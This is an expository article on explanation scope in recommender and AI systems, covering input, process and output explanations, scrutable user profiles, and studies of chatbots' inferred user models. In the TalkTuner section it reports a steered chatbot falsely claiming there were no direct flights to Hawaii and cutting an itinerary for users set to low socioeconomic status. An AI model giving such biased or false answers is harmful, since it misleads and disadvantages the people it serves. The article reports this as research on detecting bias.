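# Explanation Scope in AI Systems: Explaining the Input, the Algorithm or the Output

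## The three parts of a system that an explanation can cover

Explanation scope is the part of an AI system that an explanation covers. The term comes from research on recommender systems, which rank films, products, songs or news articles for each person. A recommender system stores information about a person, runs an algorithm on it and produces a result, and its designers can explain any of these three parts. An input explanation shows people what information the system has about them and, ideally, how it arrived at that information. A process explanation describes how the algorithm turns this information into results. An output explanation, such as the line "because you watched" above a row of films, gives the reason for one particular result. The same division applies to other AI systems that adapt to their users, such as a chatbot that keeps notes on the people who talk to it.

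### From behaviour data to a ranked list

A recommender system first collects behaviour data, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and reading times. It uses this data to build a user model, a stored or inferred description of a person's interests, traits or knowledge. It then scores every candidate item for this user, sorts the items by score and displays the top of the list. Input scope covers the user model, process scope covers the scoring and sorting, and output scope covers an item on the finished list.

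The user model depends on the method. Content-based filtering describes items by their features (the genre and director of a film, the price and brand of a camera) and users by their interest in those features. Zhang and Chen (2020) point out in *Explainable Recommendation* that this makes explaining fairly easy, because people already understand the features.

Collaborative filtering relies on other people's ratings. The lecture slides *Explanations in recommender systems* break the user-based version into three steps: customers rate products, the system finds customers with similar ratings (the "neighbours"), and it fills in a customer's missing ratings by combining the neighbours' ratings. The item-based version finds similar items and predicts a rating from the ratings of those items. Each version provides a simple explanation for its recommendations, such as "people like you loved this"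 for the user-based version and "this resembles things you loved before" for the item-based one.

Matrix factorisation, a later form of collaborative filtering, is harder to explain. It compresses the table of ratings into a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and it predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Nobody chose these numbers to represent anything, and Zhang and Chen note that they have no intuitive meaning. A designer can therefore say little about why an item was recommended, except that it got a high score. Explaining the input is even harder, because people can't interpret a user model made of unnamed numbers.

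Working systems often chain several methods. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender that drew on the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. The first stage took five artists named by a participant, found the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes, and used their listening habits to pick 20 artists. The second stage gathered the 25 most popular songs by each of these artists, 500 in all, and ran them through 100 decision trees trained on musical features such as tempo and key. The eight songs with the most confident positive predictions became the playlist. A full explanation of the process that chose these eight songs has to cover both stages.

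### One ranking, three explanations

A much smaller system is enough to show how the scopes differ. Suppose a news service sorts its articles by three topics: privacy, recommender systems and robotics. From a user's reading history it has derived the user model (0.8, 0.6, 0), which stands for a strong interest in privacy, a somewhat weaker one in recommender systems and none in robotics. Each article has a description in the same form, plus a popularity figure between 0 and 1. The service computes the match between user and article as a dot product, which means that it multiplies the two lists topic by topic and adds up the results. For article A this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The score then mixes match and popularity:

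score = 0.7 × match + 0.3 × popularity

| Article | Privacy, recommender systems, robotics | Match | Popularity | Score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.732 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.830 | 1 |
| C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.402 | 3 |

Article A matches the user's interests best, but B comes first because it is so much more popular.

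An input explanation of this ranking could read: "Based on the articles you opened this spring, we estimate your interest in privacy at 0.8, in recommender systems at 0.6 and in robotics at 0." The user can check these scores against her own sense of her interests, and if she has recently taken up robotics, she knows which one to correct. But the explanation leaves out popularity, so she would wrongly expect A at the top based on her interests alone.

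A process explanation could read: "We score each article 70% on how well its topics match your interests and 30% on its popularity with all our readers." She then knows that a popular article can outrank a closer match. She can't tell whether that happened here, because the same formula produces different lists for different people. For someone whose interests are reversed, (0.6, 0.8, 0), A ranks first, with 0.760 against 0.690 for B.

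The output explanation is "We recommend B because you like privacy." This is true, since her interest in privacy supplies 0.56 of B's 0.83 points, but it omits popularity, which supplies the other 0.27. On match alone, B would score below A, 0.56 to 0.672. The omission matters when she tries to predict how other articles will rank. Suppose the service adds an article D, which is also entirely about privacy but has a popularity of only 0.1. A user who has seen only the output explanation would expect D to appear right next to B, but D scores 0.590 and ranks below A.

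If she can see the user model, the formula, and each article's topics and popularity, she can work out the whole list herself. She can also work out how to change it. If she raises her interest in recommender systems from 0.6 to 0.8, A's score rises to 0.844, above B's, which stays at 0.830. She needs both the user model and the formula to predict this.

A longer output explanation, such as "0.56 points for your interest in privacy and 0.27 for popularity", can account for all of B's score, but it still covers only B. She would need several such explanations to reconstruct the formula.

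### Mental models, soundness and completeness

To predict or steer a system, people use a mental model, their internal picture of how it works. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds. Someone with a functional model knows how to use the system, while someone with a structural model also knows how and why it works. The paper gives the example of a person who can use a computer perfectly well but has no idea what to do when it fails to power on. In the news example, a functional model might be "if I open articles about privacy, I get more of them". A structural model would include the 30% for popularity.

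Researchers still use this pair of terms, now for newer kinds of AI. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, and planted mistakes in its suggestions to see who would catch them. Half of the participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The experiment was small and the mistakes were staged, but the result is a reason not to assume that a structural model automatically makes people more careful.

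Explanations can mislead people by being false or by leaving things out. In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues defined a measure for each fault, using terms from formal logic. Soundness, "nothing but the truth", is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system. Completeness, "the whole truth", is the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system. They varied the two independently in the explanations of their music recommender. They lowered soundness by explaining a single tree with one musical feature instead of the 100 trees the system used. They lowered completeness by showing participants five of the 15 neighbours and leaving out the overview of the algorithm.

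"Because you like privacy" is sound but incomplete. "Because B fits your interests best" would be unsound, since A fits them better. Even the full arithmetic for B completely explains only B's score, because it doesn't cover how the service got 0.8 from a reading history.

Completeness is different from level of detail, which is the amount of information that an explanation gives within its scope. A system could tell a user "You like privacy" or "your interest in privacy is 0.8", or it could list the twelve articles behind that figure. These are all input explanations, at three levels of detail, and none of them explains any part of the formula.

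Asking people how well they understand a system is also different from testing their understanding. Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim (2024), in *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability*, distinguish objective transparency, where the system reveals its actual mechanism, from user-perceived transparency, which is the user's own opinion of how well the system explains itself. Users can perceive a system as transparent even when its objective transparency is low. A user of the news service may be content with "because you like privacy" and rate the service as transparent. To measure her understanding, a researcher could ask her to predict where the service will place article D.

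### What explanations are for

Whether a gap in an explanation is a fault depends on what the designer wanted to achieve. Most of the literature uses a list of seven aims that Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff drew up in 2007. The definitions below follow the short versions in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) and use the news service as an example.

| Aim | Meaning | In the news example |
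| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | The user learns that popularity counts |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | The user corrects the 0 for robotics |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | The user relies on the list |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | The user opens the article that is worth her time |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | The user opens B |
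| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | The user chooses within seconds |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | The user enjoys the service more |

These aims can conflict, so Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, ask evaluators to state which aim they are testing and to use a measure that suits it. Persuasiveness and effectiveness are the obvious example. If the goal is to get clicks on B, "because you like privacy" is probably the better explanation. If the goal is to help the user find what she would most like to read, it is better to tell her that B's position is due to its popularity, so that she looks at A as well. A study that counts only clicks would favor the first explanation, and it would not measure the transparency of either one.

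### Other meanings of "scope" and "input"

In the wider field of explainable AI, "scope" usually refers to whether an explanation is local, covering one result, or global, covering the system's overall behaviour. Zhang and Chen use the terms this way when they describe models whose decision mechanism is "locally or globally transparent". This distinction only partly matches the one between input, process and output explanations. Output explanations are local by definition. A process explanation is global if it gives the formula, and local if it walks through the formula for article B. An input explanation fits neither label very well, because it concerns a single person but is relevant to every result that person gets.

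In *Open, Scrutable and Explainable Interest Models for Transparent Recommendation*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021) avoided the clash by using "focus" for the choice between input, process and output, and they listed "scope" as a separate design choice. Three years later, Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim used "scope" for the three parts, so the term has different meanings in the two papers.

"Input" causes even more confusion. In machine learning, it can mean the training data or the features of the case at hand, such as the income and debts on a loan application. Kulesza and colleagues used it in their 2013 study for the song features that the recommender could use. Guesmi and colleagues use it for both the raw data (in their case a researcher's publications and tweets) and the interest model that the system derives from them. In work on explanation scope, the word mainly refers to the derived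 part, the user model. A statement such as "we look at topics and popularity" lists inputs in the 2013 sense, but a user can't learn from it what the service has stored about her, so by scope it belongs to a process explanation.

### How researchers came to divide explanations this way

Earlier classifications of explanations used other criteria. *A Taxonomy for Generating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Friedrich and Zanker, 2011) classifies explanations along three dimensions: whether the explanation draws on the system's real reasoning (a white box) or treats the system as a black box, which recommendation method the system uses, and what categories of information go into the explanation. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) lists these categories as the user model, the recommended item and the alternative items. The early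 taxonomy therefore included the user model as information for explaining an item, but did not yet cover explanations of the user model itself.

Nunes and Jannach derived their categories from 217 studies of recommender, expert and decision support systems. They labelled the content of each explanation and found 17 kinds of information, which fell into four groups: the user's preferences and inputs, the inference process, background information, and the alternatives with their features. The first two groups resemble input and process scope but don't match them exactly, because Nunes and Jannach sort explanations by the information they contain, whereas scope sorts them by the part of the system they explain. For example, "Because you like privacy" belongs in their first group because it names a user preference that counted in article B's favour, but by scope it is an output explanation because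 it explains B's place on the list. Their review also included only explanations related to a specific decision, so it would have excluded a page that only shows users their profile.

Zhang and Chen classify explainable recommenders by the kind of information they display and the kind of model that generates the explanation. They also distinguish model-intrinsic explanations, which come directly from a model that people can follow, from post-hoc explanations, which a second model produces after an opaque one has made its decision. Chatti and colleagues matched two of their three scopes to these approaches, process explanations to model-intrinsic and output explanations to post-hoc, and added the user model as the third thing to explain. A 2016 review of interactive recommenders by Chen He and co-workers, which Chatti and colleagues cite, had already applied the same three-way split to user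 control. It distinguishes control over the input (the profile), the process (the algorithm's parameters) and the output (the recommendations).

Matching output scope to post-hoc methods confuses what an explanation covers with how the designers produce it. The longer explanation of article B, with its 0.56 and 0.27 points, covers a single result but comes directly from the formula. The survey also supports this distinction, since Chatti and colleagues found that most of the explanations they reviewed stayed close to the underlying algorithm. It is therefore safer to define output scope as covering one particular result, and to leave open whether the reason given is the real one or a justification, meaning a plausible reason that need not reflect the computation.

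The same survey has the best available count of which scopes researchers have worked on. Chatti and colleagues searched four databases for work published between 2000 and 2021 and narrowed 440 results to 33 working recommender tools that use charts as explanations. Of these, 32 explained their outputs, 11 explained the process and 10 explained the input; many covered more than one. The only tool without an output explanation was System U, which displays a person's personality traits, needs and values. The process explanations ranged from a simple flow chart in PARIS-ad, which recommends advertisements, to a five-layer network diagram in SmallWorld, which recommends items based on a user's social connections.

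These figures describe research prototypes with visual explanations, so they are a poor guide to commercial services or to explanations in plain text. But they are lopsided enough to show where researchers put their effort. Of the ten tools that explained the input, four displayed the user model and the other six also let people change it. None of the 33 tools explained how the system had generated the user model, and Guesmi and colleagues built their research system RIMA to fill that gap.

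## The case for showing people the system's model of them

The argument for input explanation is that people can check it against what they already know. Few readers of a news service could say whether 30% is a sensible weight for popularity, but any of them can judge the statement "you have no interest in robotics". A reader who finds it wrong can correct it in one place, and the correction affects every article the service ranks for her afterwards. In the news service example, raising her interest in robotics from 0 to 0.8 takes article C from 0.402 to 0.850 points, and from last place to first. Seeing the user model also lets her spot the error, whereas a reader who sees only the ranked list can't tell whether the service has misjudged her or has found no good articles on robotics.

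### Scrutable user models and open learner models

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, made this argument about personalised software in general. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) imagines a reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her and offers her something about Flipper films. If Jane wants to know why, the newspaper has to show her the value it stores for her interest in such films and a record of how it arrived at that value. Perhaps she gave high ratings to several children's films about animals, or ordered some from an online shop that passes its data on.

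Kay argues for scrutability mainly because people should be able to feel in control. Someone who knows that a page is tailored to her will wonder what other people see and whether she is missing something. Kay's group therefore developed a way of storing user models, called accretion, that lets the interface show where each piece of information came from and how the system interpreted it.

Much of the early work was in education, where the user model is a learner model, an estimate of what a student knows. An open learner model is one the student can see. Kay's *Learner Control* describes a shift in the field's goal from building clever teachers to giving students more control over their learning, especially over the learner model. *Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (2000) presents one system with this later goal, ADAPT-Tutor, which lets students find out how it has adapted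 a document to them and change their student model to adapt it differently. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a small qualitative evaluation of a later Sydney system, Tutor3. Participants could generally understand how the system had adapted the material and how to control this, but the evaluation also exposed serious difficulties in supporting scrutability.

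Newer systems use the learner model to explain recommendations. Mastery Grids, which Guesmi and colleagues describe, recommends exercises and highlights the concepts in each one according to the student's learner model. Students can't correct this model. One argument for that restriction is that a student who believes she has mastered fractions can easily be mistaken, whereas a reader who says she likes robotics is usually right. The claim that people are good judges of their own profiles is therefore stronger for tastes than for knowledge.

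Recommender systems took up the idea more slowly. Guesmi and colleagues trace the first scrutable explanations to a holiday recommender in a 2006 Sydney thesis. Its users could ask why the system had assumed, for example, that they had a low budget, and change the assumption on the page that gave the answer. In 2018, David Graus and co-workers argued for opening and explaining the profiles behind recommendations. They expected this to let people give feedback on their profiles and use them to explore their own preferences. They called the second benefit self-actualisation.

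### From film ratings to five sentences

Most recommenders store a history of each user's clicks or ratings, not a profile that a person could read. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, point out that such a system can show users its model of them only by listing everything they have rated. To correct that model, someone who no longer likes science fiction would have to find and change her ratings of many separate films.

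Balog and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a film recommender that describes people by sets of films instead. A set consists of all films to which users of the site MovieLens have attached the same tag, such as "twist ending" or "science fiction". The system converts a person's ratings to a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) and computes a weight for each tag:

weight of a tag = average rating of the films with that tag

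Suppose a woman has rated 80 films, 30 of them science fiction. She disliked 24 of these and liked the other six, which are all about space exploration. Her weight for science fiction is (6 − 24) / 30 = −0.6. This is a fair average but a bad description, because it hides the six films she enjoyed. The system therefore also computes weights for pairs of tags:

weight of a pair = average rating of the films with both tags − weight of the first tag

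Her average for science fiction about space exploration is 1, so the weight of the pair is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. Fixed templates turn such results into sentences, in this case "You don't like science fiction movies unless they are about space exploration." Other templates use "especially if", "especially if not" and "if". Each sentence ends with an example from the films the person has rated, because preliminary tests showed that examples made the meaning of the tags clearer.

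A profile with a sentence for every tag would be as unreadable as the list of ratings, so the system has to choose. It discards tags that apply to too few of the person's films and tags whose average rating doesn't differ significantly from zero. It then gives each remaining statement a usefulness score, which for a single tag is:

usefulness = coverage × significance × size of the weight

Coverage is the share of the person's rated films that have the tag or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. For science fiction it is 30/80, or 0.375. A tag that applied to 78 of her 80 films would get only 2/80, because we would learn almost nothing about her in particular from it. The significance factor has a maximum of 2 and is lower for averages based on few or contradictory ratings. Here it is 2, so the statement about science fiction scores 0.375 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.45. The system picks the statement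 with the highest score, recalculates the coverage of the others without the films this statement already accounts for, and repeats the process until it has five statements.

In the fully transparent version, the recommender uses only the tags in these five sentences. It ranks a film higher for each liked tag and lower for each disliked one, in proportion to the weights. A person can set a tag's weight to 1 or −1, or delete the tag, and her next recommendations will use the change. If the woman in the example changes her mind about science fiction, she can correct one sentence instead of 30 ratings.

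### What the sentences cost in accuracy

Balog and colleagues tested how much accuracy a recommender loses when it has to work from a readable profile. They recruited 122 people on a crowdsourcing platform, and each rated between 20 and 80 films. In a second round, the participants checked their five sentences and then rated 20 more films, pooled from the recommendations of several methods. The table gives the results as NDCG@5 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a method places the films a person likes best at the top of its first five recommendations.

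| Method | NDCG@5 |
| --- | --- |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.452 |
| BPR-SLIM, a stronger collaborative method | 0.624 |
| The most popular films, the same for everyone | 0.721 |
| Five sentences | 0.543 |
| Five sentences plus popularity | 0.748 |
| All candidate statements plus popularity | 0.782 |

The version with five sentences and popularity beat both collaborative methods, and restricting it to five sentences lowered its score by less than 5% compared with using all the candidate statements. But most of its performance came from popularity, which none of the sentences mentions. Recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.721, and without popularity the five sentences fell below BPR-SLIM.

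The tag-based method also did worse on a standard test with 1,000 MovieLens users. Even with all its candidate statements and popularity, it scored 0.228 on the same kind of measure, against 0.341 for item-based collaborative filtering and 0.359 for BPR-SLIM. The scores are too low for all methods because the test counts every film a person hasn't rated as a bad recommendation, and 85% of the tag-based method's top ten were unrated. Together, the two tests suggest that a readable profile could compete with collaborative filtering in 2019, though how far it fell behind depended heavily on the test.

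Participants corrected each sentence of their profile by choosing the longest version that was true of them, from the full sentence down to "you like this one film" or nothing. They accepted in full only 57% of the sentences with one tag and 34% of those with two. This supports the claim that a readable profile exposes errors, since no participant could have found them in a table of ratings.

The evidence that correcting the errors helped is weaker. When the system replaced the rejected sentences with the next best candidates, the score rose from 0.748 to 0.751 with popularity and fell from 0.543 to 0.530 without it. Neither change was statistically significant. Balog and colleagues suspect that they made too little use of the feedback, because they removed what people rejected but didn't strengthen what people confirmed.

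### Profiles in ordinary language

Tags and templates limit what a person can express. Three years later, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing them with a short text that the user can freely rewrite. One program would write the text from the person's behaviour, and a second would recommend items using only that text. If the second program also used hidden data, it could keep acting on an interest that the user had deleted.

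In an invented example, a film fan liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover*. The first draft of his profile describes him as liking films about prison and disliking romantic comedies. Both guesses are reasonable but wrong. He deletes the mention of prison films and explains that he dislikes drunken antics but enjoys more refined romantic comedies. *Roman Holiday* then replaces the prison drama *The Green Mile* in his recommendations. He could hardly have expressed this distinction by rating films, and he could have expressed it with tags only if somebody had created the right ones.

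On this view, free text also lets people describe what they would like to watch in future, even if it differs from what they have watched. New users can describe themselves before they have rated anything, and anyone can copy their profile to another service. If edits visibly improve the recommendations, people also have a reason to keep their profiles up to date.

Radlinski and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties. Language is ambiguous, a longer text is more accurate but takes more effort to check, and people's stated preferences often differ from what they choose. Users of early document-filtering systems, which a 1963 survey covered, could amend their profiles but didn't manage to improve their results. Radlinski and colleagues suspect that the keywords in those profiles were the reason. Their own evidence was a demonstration with Google's language model LaMDA, which produced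 sensible film recommendations from one-line descriptions after being given three examples. Its output also included the false claim that *Se7en* reveals its killer at the beginning.

Language models have since made such profiles practical. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies of recommenders with natural-language profiles found them about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate, especially for new users. A 2024 study by Ramos and co-workers claimed that a written profile can match or beat a person's full review history as a basis for predictions. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested this claim with smaller, openly available language models on film and travel reviews. Accuracy is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2019, although some of these systems need extra training to reach that accuracy.

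*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a method for adding a readable profile to existing collaborative filtering models. A user could then, for instance, ask for a particular mood or genre for a while without erasing her long-term tastes.

It is harder to establish whether edits change what people see. Much of the research uses simulated edits, in which a program alters a profile and researchers check whether the recommendations change accordingly. These tests can show that a system is steerable, but not that real people will make useful changes. *CLEAR* (2026) goes further by building an editable profile into a working recommendation service. The user's edits permanently override the system's inferences, so a stray click shouldn't restore a deleted interest. The paper also measures which components of the service use the edits. This matters in a large recommender,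 where one component gathers candidates and others rank them, because an edit that reaches only the first may make little difference to the final list.

### Explaining where an inferred interest came from

A readable profile shows a user that the system lists robotics among her interests, but not why. Without the reason, she may not know whether to correct the entry or the data behind it. Guesmi and colleagues designed RIMA to provide that reason. It recommends tweets to researchers based on their own publications and tweets.

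RIMA extracts key phrases from these texts and matches them to Wikipedia pages, so that different wordings of the same subject count as one interest. It displays a person's 15 main interests of the past five years as a word cloud. From there, the user can ask for an explanation at three levels of detail:

- At the basic level, she moves the pointer over an interest and sees its source, which is her publications, her tweets or both.
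- At the intermediate level, she clicks on the interest and sees the passages it came from, with the phrase highlighted in the tweet, title or abstract.
- At the advanced level, she sees how the algorithm inferred the interest, step by step, using an example.

Each level helps with a different kind of mistake. If RIMA has picked up an interest from a joke on Twitter, the source alone may be enough to reveal the mistake. The passages would expose a phrase taken out of context. If the phrase is right but the interest is not, the user needs to see the extraction algorithm to find out what went wrong. This advanced level still belongs to input scope because the algorithm it explains builds the user model. A separate algorithm selects the tweets. It converts the interests and the candidate tweets into vectors and displays tweets whose similarity to the interests exceeds 40%, according to *On-demand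 Personalized Explanation for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021).

Users can also add and remove interests or change their weights with sliders, and watch the order of the tweets change. Guesmi and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, whose responses were generally positive. Two wanted explanations because their profiles contained wrong or unexpected interests, while others were just curious. Participants preferred different levels of detail, which is an argument for offering all three. The interviews were too few to show whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding. The group later ran an experiment comparing input with output explanations.

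### Reading a user model inside a chatbot

A chatbot may adapt its answers to a user without storing a profile of them. The relevant information is then somewhere in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to extract this information. Its prototype, TalkTuner, displays a chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation.

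They used the openly available model LLaMa2Chat-13B and read its activations with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the user is an adolescent. To train the probes, the team needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play the users and generated 13,900 artificial conversations. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another attribute, and trained the probes on the activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

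The team trained a second set of probes to change the chatbot's answers. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the model's layers, which pushed its internal state towards a setting such as "high socioeconomic status". For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, each under two opposite settings, and had GPT-4 judge which answer came from which setting. It was right in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects were disturbing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights. With the user set to low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

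Nineteen people then used the dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 58.6% of the time for women and 70.4% for men. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard. Several participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average, but most of them came from science or technology and nine had doctorates.

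The study is good evidence that people without access to a model's code can find its biases if they have the right controls. The probe accuracies are weaker evidence of a user model than they seem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the classification without a language model, using only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, and reached 91% to 98% accuracy, about as good as the probes. The artificial users' wording evidently revealed their attributes, so a probe could succeed by detecting that wording, whether or not the chatbot had a model of the user. As the paper notes, this doesn't show that the chatbot lacks one. Testing for a user model would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

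The steering results don't depend on the probes' accuracy, and they show that the chatbot's answers change when its internal state is moved in these directions. The user study also hints that the dashboard's estimates reflect how the chatbot treats people. One man's dashboard listed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the estimate was wrong, it matched how the chatbot was treating him, which is what a user needs to know.

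Later work has extended the method to other models and attributes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on several chat models and reached 100% accuracy in the middle layers. But the users in its training examples stated their demographic group when they introduced themselves, so the answer was in the text here too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compressed the activations of three models into a "user vector" and read 13 attributes from it almost as accurately as from the full activations. A vector this small could make a dashboard easier to build, but it would need the same check against the wording of the conversation.

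### Topic lists and memory pages

The profiles that people can see in everyday services are much simpler. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature shows users a list of topics based on their activity in the app. It came to the main feed on 10 June 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users can add and remove interests, and the changes apply to the main feed, the short videos in Reels and the Explore page, according to Ziyauddin (2026) in *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*.

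Despite its name, the feature explains the input, not the algorithm. A user learns that Instagram lists pottery among her interests, but not how much weight that interest gets relative to a post's popularity or the accounts she follows. The controls are limited in the same way. Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram was testing more controls by the end of June, but Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that these still left out some of the changes users most wanted. Editing a list of topics can only correct mistakes about topics, so it can't address other complaints about a feed.

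Chatbots with a memory may offer a similar page. In 2024, OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT that listed the facts the chatbot had saved about a user, such as a dietary preference, and let her delete them. Such a page is easy to read because the notes are in plain language, but it covers only what the system has written down. If a chatbot also adjusts its answers to clues in how someone writes, as the TalkTuner study suggests, the page won't show this, and a user who deletes every note could still get the shorter itinerary.

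### Explaining the training data

The case for showing people the data behind a system also applies to data that isn't about them. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) tested explanations of training data, the examples from which a system has learned. Training data is "input" in the machine-learning sense. It isn't part of anyone's user model, but it can show users whether the system has learned from people like them.

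Their explanations used questions and answers to cover how the developers had collected the data, whom it represented, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. The 27 participants looked at four fictional systems, including one that recommended bail decisions and one that assessed university applications. For two of the systems, the explanation included obvious warning signs, such as small samples and an unbalanced mix of genders and races. Participants considered these systems less fair than the two with balanced data and trusted them less, with a median trust score of 26.5 versus 31 on a scale from 6 to 42.

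Machine learning experts and complete beginners gave similar ratings, and beginners spotted biases in the demographic charts without help. This fits the claim that people can judge data without technical knowledge, although groups of eight to ten people are too small to rule out a difference. Most participants said that their trust depended on the content of the explanation, but five of the 27 trusted the systems more just because they came with an explanation. Anik and Bunt had no group without explanations, so they couldn't measure the size of this effect.

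### Objections to showing the profile

The most basic objection is that many systems, such as those based on matrix factorisation, have nothing suitable to show, because their user models consist of unnamed numbers. Balog and colleagues avoided this problem by building a different recommender. Other designers keep the numbers and add a readable profile or a set of probes. This lets them explain an existing system, but the displayed profile may not be the one the system uses. Even a faithful translation will be incomplete. TalkTuner shows only the four attributes its designers chose to look for, and the chatbot may be responding to others.

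Profiles can also upset people. Five of the 19 participants in the TalkTuner study said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and one said she felt a little offended at being misunderstood. Another participant pointed out that correcting a profile can be unpleasant too, if a poor person has to mark herself as poor. A profile in plain language is also easier to misuse than a list of numbers, because anyone who gets hold of it can read it. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* therefore advises designers to treat such profiles as personal data and to check them for bias. These are good reasons to take care over which attributes to display and who can see them, but weaker reasons to hide the profile from its subject, since the system will draw the same inferences either way. One TalkTuner participant preferred to see the user model and be able to adjust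 it.

A user's approval doesn't prove that a profile is precise or accurate. People can easily agree with a vague description such as "you like TV shows", which is why Balog and colleagues made precision one of their requirements. People may also edit a profile to match the person they would like to be, for example by asking for documentaries that they then ignore. Radlinski and colleagues count the freedom to state such aspirations as a benefit, but the aspirations can make a profile less accurate. Even an accurate profile doesn't prove that the system is good. Ten TalkTuner participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had judged them correctly, but a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them poor travel advice.

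Input explanation alone doesn't show people how the system uses their profile or, as in the news example, how much weight it gives to popularity. The participants in Balog's study could correct all five of their sentences without learning that popularity had a large influence on their recommendations. Sliders help somewhat, because people can change a value and see what happens, but they would need many trials to discover a factor that has no slider. Kay observed in 2001 that some of Jane's questions about her newspaper involved both the user model and the mechanisms that select the news. In a 2003 statement quoted in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency*, she and her co-workers asked that users be able to scrutinise the model together with "the associated personalisation processes".

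## The case for explaining how the algorithm works

A reader can correct every entry in her profile and still not know how the news service will use it. To reliably predict results they haven't seen, people need to know the rule that produces them, which here is the scoring formula that gives popularity a 30% weight.

The formula also reveals faults that no profile could. An article that nobody has read yet has a popularity of 0, so its score can't exceed 0.7, however well it suits her. B scores 0.830, so a new article can't overtake it without first finding readers some other way. She can't fix this by editing her interests, but she can complain, and an engineer will then know which term to change.

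Explaining the process also matters for accountability. If the publisher quietly added 0.2 points to every article from an advertiser, all the profiles would still be accurate, and the explanation "because you like privacy" would still be true. Only an account of the scoring would reveal the bonus. The formula also contains no personal data, so the publisher could show it to journalists and regulators without revealing anything about individual readers.

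### Teaching people how a music recommender works

Process explanations would be unnecessary if people learned the system's rule by using it. Kulesza and colleagues could check this in a 2012 study because they taught only some participants how the system worked before everyone used it for several days. The system was AuPair, an internet radio service they built with more than 36,000 songs by over 5,300 artists. Listeners started a station by naming an artist and could then steer it by rating songs, commenting on a song's features ("too mellow"), or telling the station to prefer or avoid music that fitted a certain description.

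The 62 participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and only one had any background in computer science. Kulesza and colleagues randomly assigned 32 of them to a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the engine worked. Both groups learned, for example, that a station plays similar artists, but only the second learned that AuPair judged similarity by the words people use to describe artists, and that it used a standard measure of how important each word is. Because of this measure, a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steers the station better than a common one such as "oldies".

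Both groups then answered six multiple-choice questions. Each one described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also stated how many answers they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The comprehension score combined the two:

comprehension score = sum of (correctness × confidence) over the six questions

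Correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8. Scores range from −24, for a person who is always certain and always wrong, to +24.

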